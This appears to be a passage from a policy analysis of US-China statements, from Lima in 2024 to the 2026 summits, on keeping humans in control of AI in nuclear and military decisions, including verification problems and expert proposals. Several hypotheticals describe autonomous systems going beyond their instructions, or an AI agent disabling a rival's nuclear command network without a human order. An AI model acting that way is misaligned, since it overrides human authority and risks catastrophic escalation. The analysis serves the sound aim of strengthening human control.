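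In his 2025 testimony, Cotton said that Strategic Command would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", while keeping it subordinate to human authority. He also spoke of opportunities to "bridge the gap" towards adopting AI in the nuclear systems architecture, which implies that adoption was incomplete. Fujimoto and Benz describe a broader plan, the Pentagon's strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, which would connect sensors and commanders across the armed services. Its three parts are "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second, where it would organise and analyse information so that commanders can decide faster. One of the plan's five lines of effort is to integrate NC3 into the network.

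If the Pentagon carries out this plan, AI in the conventional part of the network could shape what a president sees in a nuclear crisis, even if the nuclear part has none. This is an inference from the plan. The clearest current American uses of AI, such as research on the nuclear stockpile and maintenance of the B-52 bomber, are further from a launch decision.

Saalman's claims about China are stronger in the summary than in the detailed findings. The summary says that China has integrated AI into the DF-26 missile, hypersonic glide vehicles, early-warning platforms and two bombers. But the chapter itself says that AI pattern recognition "would" improve the DF-26's aim and that the bombers "may" have some AI. AI use in these systems is better described as possible than as documented.

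The firmer Chinese evidence concerns sensors and data. A state missile company began work in 2015 on using AI to recognise targets by combining data from several radars. In 2020 the PLA bought a satellite subsystem for analysing geographical data, and in 2022 a Chinese satellite with onboard AI reportedly tracked an American aircraft carrier. Any of these could help a nuclear force find targets or detect an attack, but none shows AI in China's nuclear chain of command. Saalman cites research suggesting that in a nuclear war, orders would most likely go straight from the Central Military Commission to the launch units.

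Chinese experts have worried about the same problem as American experts. Lu Chuanying, who took part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, warned in 2025 that opaque AI in nuclear control systems could complicate decisions and make people doubt the systems in an emergency.

### China's early warning and the time to decide

China's move towards launch on warning, firing after detecting an attack but before it lands, may affect human control as much as its use of AI does. China has traditionally planned to retaliate after absorbing an attack, which gives its leaders time to establish what happened. Under launch on warning, they would have to decide within the flight time of the incoming missiles, roughly half an hour for an intercontinental missile.

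The Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic of China 2025* (2025) gives the most detailed public account. The department assesses that China "probably made progress" in 2024 towards an "early warning counterstrike" capability, its term for something like launch on warning. Chinese infrared satellites can reportedly detect a missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Large ground radars can probably then confirm the alert. In December 2024 the PLA fired several intercontinental missiles in quick succession, as such a counterstrike would require, and the department thinks the PLA has loaded more than 100 silos with missiles for this purpose.

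Independent analysts accept some of this. Korda (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon’s (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report* that, if the account is accurate, the satellites and radars would give China the kind of double check that the United States and Russia use. Two different types of sensor would have to agree before leaders authorised a launch. In the hypothetical case above, a leader who waited for the radar would have learned that there were no missiles.

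But Korda's team at the Federation of American Scientists could not confirm the number of loaded silos from commercial satellite images. SIPRI later gave a higher figure, hundreds of missiles by January 2026, according to Defence Industry Europe's *SIPRI says nuclear-armed states are expanding and modernising arsenals*. Loaded silos do not prove that China has adopted launch on warning. The Arms Control Association's *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* treats the Pentagon's claim as unconfirmed. The Center for Global Security Research's *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture* (2026) says uncertainty about China's growing arsenal has led some US officials to assume the worst, including that China has abandoned no first use.

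The Department of Defense does not mention AI in its passage on early warning. It is reasonable to expect China to use AI for early warning, because the system has to sort through a lot of data in a few minutes, but this is an inference.

### The easy case

Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in 2026 that public discussion wrongly starts from the scenario of an algorithm deciding by itself to launch a nuclear weapon. It said governments have found that scenario "relatively easy to disavow" but have not yet formally committed to renouncing it. It also argued that AI's military consequences "run through organizations" and depend less on what any one model can do, because militaries benefit from a technology mainly by working it into their training, doctrine and routines.

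In the false alarm example, this argument applies to choices made long before the crisis. Someone had to set the confidence threshold at which the software raises an alarm, and decide how much weight to give the loss of the silos. Officers may or may not have practised overruling the system. The Lima commitment does not affect any of these choices. It also does not mention decision-support systems, the software that helps commanders with targeting, planning and intelligence. Palayer and Bruun (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, found that the international debate on military AI has widened since 2023 from autonomous weapons to include these systems.

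A defender of the commitment could answer that Biden and Xi were able to agree because they left out support functions. Both militaries want AI for analysis and planning, so a broader promise would have required them to give something up and raised awkward questions about which systems it covered. China's different responses to the Seoul and Lima wordings are some evidence for this argument.

The promise may also matter more than "easy to disavow" implies. A country that fears losing its leaders or most of its missiles in a first strike has a reason to automate retaliation. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University that raised the related fear that American AI could help find and track China's mobile missile launchers. If such fears grow, a promise of human control over the decision could become harder to keep.

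There is also a case for not restricting some uses of AI, because they might make a mistaken launch less likely. *Out of the Loop Again* reports the argument that AI could make early warning more accurate, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) interviewed 32 experts for NTI's *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, which lists greater confidence in warnings among the opportunities and new pathways to nuclear escalation among the risks. The interviews collected a range of opinions and did not test any system. The Tsinghua report similarly argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when countries do not trust each other. It also warned that the same technology could put leaders under more pressure to strike first if it made their missiles easier to find.

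## Has the commitment lasted, and what would make it firmer?

Neither government appears to have withdrawn the Lima commitment, but Trump and Xi do not appear to have repeated it. They discussed human control of AI in September and November 2026, but the main official accounts of those talks do not mention the decision to use nuclear weapons. The commitment is hard to enforce because it is not legally binding and neither country can see inside the other's nuclear command system.

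### What experts think it is worth

Experts who value the commitment mostly see it as something to build on. Saalman found signs that both countries were integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems but still considered the commitment an important point of agreement, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026). *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025), an opinion piece in Modern Diplomacy, uses the commitment as the basis for a wider understanding in which both governments would formally acknowledge the danger of relying too much on military AI.

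Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) gives a more general reason to take small steps like this one seriously. New START, the treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor. In May, members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to agree on a final document at their review conference. Perry World House doubts that the Cold War model of arms control can work for three large nuclear powers, and thinks states may find it easier to agree on AI in the nuclear domain than on other nuclear or AI questions.

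The case against the commitment is that neither military had to give anything up, as Joe Wang's remark about low-hanging fruit had implied a year earlier. Biden was also about to leave office. Perry World House is optimistic about the field but evidently does not count the Lima sentence as a formal commitment.

Biden's departure weakens the American side of the commitment more than the Chinese side. The United States already held the principle, so the Lima meeting's contribution was to add the agreement of Xi, who is still in power. His agreement had not been certain after Seoul.

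### What the statement binds a successor to

A treaty binds a country rather than the leader who signs it, so a new president inherits it and has to follow a procedure to leave. The Lima commitment is a political statement and creates no such duty. Trump could abandon it without notifying China, asking Congress or even saying that he had done so, and China would have no legal grounds for complaint. He would face political consequences only if people found out and cared.

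Political statements can last if later leaders choose to repeat them. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The leaders of five nuclear-weapon states used the same words in January 2022, and Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin used them again in Shenzhen in November 2026. The declaration never became a treaty, but leaders have kept using it since the Soviet Union collapsed. The Lima commitment is much newer, and no second American president has publicly renewed it in a comparable way.

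The United States could make its half of the commitment firmer by writing the "human in the loop" requirement for nuclear command into federal law, as a policy essay from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025) proposed. A future president could not then drop the requirement by signing a new memorandum, the way Trump dropped Biden's AI memorandum in June 2026. But an American law would not bind China, and Chinese officials might not believe that a president would obey it in a crisis.

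### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors cannot measure human control the way they can measure a missile. To verify the Lima commitment, they would have to establish that no machine could order a nuclear strike on its own. That would mean examining a country's whole command system, which would show its rival how to disrupt its orders in a war. The country could also change the software after the inspectors left. Even full access would not show whether the person approving an order would feel free to refuse.

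Governments have struggled to verify arms control agreements before. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) begins a discussion of arms control and AI with the test-ban talks of early 1963, when the American and Soviet positions differed only on how many inspections each side could make a year to check for secret underground tests. They never agreed on a number. That August they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and left underground tests legal. Nuclear command software is even harder to monitor, because an underground test at least produces seismic waves.

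Perry World House suggests a partial way around the secrecy. Much military AI has commercial origins, so some of the standards and testing practices for it are already public, and an agreement could refer to those more easily than to classified programmes. For example, the two governments could promise to test any AI used in early warning against a published standard. Neither could confirm that the other had run the tests, but each would know what the other had promised, which the Lima sentence does not make clear.

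Perry World House also thinks people exaggerate the worry that AI changes too fast for agreements to keep up, because agreements only need to keep pace with how fast militaries absorb the technology, which is slowly. This argument is more convincing for nuclear command, where militaries have strong reasons to be cautious, than for cyber operations, where they can put new software to use quickly.

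### Washington, September 2026

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026. Shortly before it, Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng at JPMorgan Chase's offices in New York. American officials proposed a dialogue there through which each country could notify the other of AI incidents affecting national security. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) gives this account and also quotes both governments' summaries of the summit.

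On 25 September, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents.

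China announced the same two measures, which are the seventh item on the list in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). In a separate paragraph, Xinhua also reports that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible".

The White House wrote that the two governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence" or "SI", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list uses "AI" throughout. More seriously, nobody has explained which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other, as Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel might cover a false alarm in an early-warning system, or it might be only for cyberattacks and misbehaving commercial models.

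The closest statement to the Lima commitment is in the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi told Trump that "AI must be kept under human control" and that the two countries should jointly prevent its misuse. Lonergan thinks this echoes the 2024 agreement. But the passage on AI does not mention nuclear weapons, and the ministry presents the remark as Xi's own view, not as something Trump accepted. Foreign Minister Wang Yi later said both presidents had agreed to make good use of the AI dialogue and prevent misuse, according to PTI's *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026).

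CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. The presidents created forums where officials could discuss the Lima commitment, but did not instruct them to discuss it.

### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions, and called this one of the trip's main achievements. Reuters published his remarks, which appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

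Bessent described the agreement in several ways. He said humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", that the technology should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision made with AI, while the other two cover only major actions or operations, and he did not define "major".

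He did not mention nuclear weapons either, but a nuclear strike is a major military operation. If his account is accurate, the agreement covers both the decision that Biden and Xi discussed and large conventional attacks. But it may be weaker than the Lima commitment, because a person can be involved in an operation without controlling it. An officer who watches a machine select and launch an attack is involved in some sense.

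Beijing has not confirmed this account. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should work together on AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is consistent with Bessent's account, but Xi does not mention military operations, and Xinhua does not say the two sides agreed on this point. It does say they agreed on an action plan for "strategic stability" in their relations, so the difference in wording may be deliberate.

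Trump's description was vaguer than Bessent's. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), he told NBC that he and Xi wanted "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition". The same day he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI, and Euronews contrasted the two leaders in its headline, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). He is therefore unlikely to turn the Lima sentence into a treaty, although he could still repeat it.

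China's defence ministry has not made clear whether the commitment still holds. At its monthly press conference on 26 November, six days after Bessent's interview, Chen Xi took questions for more than an hour. Xinhua's account does not mention AI, and it has him discussing nuclear weapons only in connection with Japan, which he accused of playing with fire. The ministry may see the subject as outside its responsibility. AsiaOne reported in September that the foreign ministry's arms control department is officially responsible for AI and also handles nuclear weapons, while Washington has no single office for both.

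Trump, Xi and Putin also met in Shenzhen and issued a four-point statement, published as Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The first three points are about UN reform, fuel supplies and international courts. In the fourth, the leaders repeat that a nuclear war cannot be won and say their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. The leaders do not mention AI or human control.

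Renshaw and Hunnicutt (2026), in *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, called the declaration symbolic and noted that it had no timetable or limits on weapons. Daryl Kimball, the head of the Arms Control Association, welcomed the sentence on nuclear war but told them, "We need much more than rhetoric." Still, China has long resisted formal nuclear talks, arguing that its arsenal is far smaller than the American and Russian ones, so joining a dialogue, as it has now promised, would be new. The dialogue would be an obvious place to renew the Lima commitment and ask Russia to make it too.

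| Statement | What it requires of humans | Mentions AI? | Mentions nuclear weapons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima readouts, November 2024 | Control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Yes, in the surrounding text | Yes |
| Chinese readout from Washington, September 2026 | Control of AI | Yes | Not in the passage on AI |
| Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, November 2026 | Control of AI, "always" | Yes | No |
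| Bessent's interview, November 2026 | Involvement in major military operations | Yes | No |
| Three-power declaration, November 2026 | Nothing | No | Yes |

### The Sisson and Jiang proposals

About two weeks before the Washington summit, two members of the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, Brookings senior fellow Melanie Sisson and Jiang Tianjiao, who teaches at Fudan University in Shanghai, published more detailed proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). AsiaOne's September report describes the proposals and says that neither government has publicly endorsed them.

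Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command, control and communications, or on strategically important infrastructure. An autonomous system might malfunction, go beyond its instructions or fall under someone else's control, and the country under attack would struggle to tell whether the attack was accidental or ordered.

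This would close a gap in the Lima commitment, which covers each country's decision to use its own nuclear weapons but not what its software does to the other's command system. Suppose an American AI agent, searching Chinese networks for intelligence, disables part of the system that carries orders to missile units. Nobody in Washington has decided to use a nuclear weapon, so the United States has kept the commitment. But China's leaders might think an attack was coming and that they would soon be unable to respond. Under Sisson's rule, the agent could not do this without a human order.

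Jiang proposes red lines against letting AI decide by itself to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. The first is close to the Lima commitment, though Jiang's version names AI. He also wants protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems. Neither his red lines nor Sisson's rule would forbid a cyberattack on nuclear command systems if a person ordered it. That makes the proposals easier for both militaries to accept, but leaves the militaries free to carry out a very dangerous kind of attack.

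Jiang also wants the two countries to agree on what "meaningful human control" means. Otherwise, he warns, both could use the same words to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. The American and Chinese experts in the dialogue each wrote their own version of its glossary, according to the introduction to Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, and governments may find a single definition no easier to reach. They could begin with a narrower rule, such as requiring the person approving a nuclear launch to see evidence from two different kinds of sensor.

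### Would anyone answer the hotline?

Jiang's last proposal is a military hotline for AI incidents. He imagines one country's defensive AI responding automatically to suspicious activity on its networks. The other country mistakes the response for an attack and retaliates before anyone understands what happened. With a hotline, the first country could say that the operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation.

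Carla Freeman of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies doubts that China would use such a line well. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon that Washington believed was spying crossed the United States. Freeman blames China's decision-making more than the equipment. Junior officers cannot act on their own, and nobody wants to speak to the Americans until the top leadership has decided how to respond, which "may take days if not longer".

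This objection is serious because Jiang's hotline is for incidents that could escalate within minutes, but it matters more when the malfunctioning system is Chinese. If an American system malfunctioned, the United States could send its explanation without waiting for a reply, and the message would help as long as someone in Beijing read it and passed it on. If a Chinese system malfunctioned, Chinese officers would need permission to admit it, and the Americans might wait for days. The two governments could reduce that delay by agreeing in advance on short standard messages that a duty officer may send without approval. The militaries' planned memorandum on crisis communication could include such a rule, though neither side has said it will.

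Regular talks might help too. Kelly and colleagues argue that Washington and Beijing need "a habit of talking" before the first AI crisis. The two militaries have begun to form this habit through the working group that China's Ministry of National Defense described in November. But scheduled meetings give officials time to get their answers approved, so they are a poor test of how China would behave in an emergency.

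### Confidence-building instead of arms control

Lonergan treats the September measures as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and so reduce the risk of accidental escalation. She thinks it is a mistake to judge them as arms control, since the dialogue and the channel do not limit either country's AI, change the balance of power between them or include any means of enforcement or verification. The United States and the Soviet Union used confidence-building measures during the Cold War, and Lonergan thinks their experience gives some idea of what to expect, although the politics and the technology are different now.

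She sees a tension in both countries' position. They are competing hard for military advantage from AI, but both worry about its role in nuclear decisions. In a 2021 position paper, China warned that military AI could lead to strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts. This shared worry gives them a reason to talk even while they compete. Bessent made a similar point when he said competition would not affect the understanding on human involvement.

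By Lonergan's standard, the Lima commitment is a fairly weak measure. Each government learned what the other intended, but nothing about how the other's system works. The two countries could improve on that without inspections. Each could describe, in general terms, which steps between the first warning and the launch order require a person's approval, and which of those it has promised never to automate. The descriptions would leave out a good deal and would not prove anything, but if one country later changed its description or refused to repeat it, the other would have a reason to ask why.

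The simplest way to make the commitment firmer would be for Trump and Xi to repeat it in the same words. They are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.
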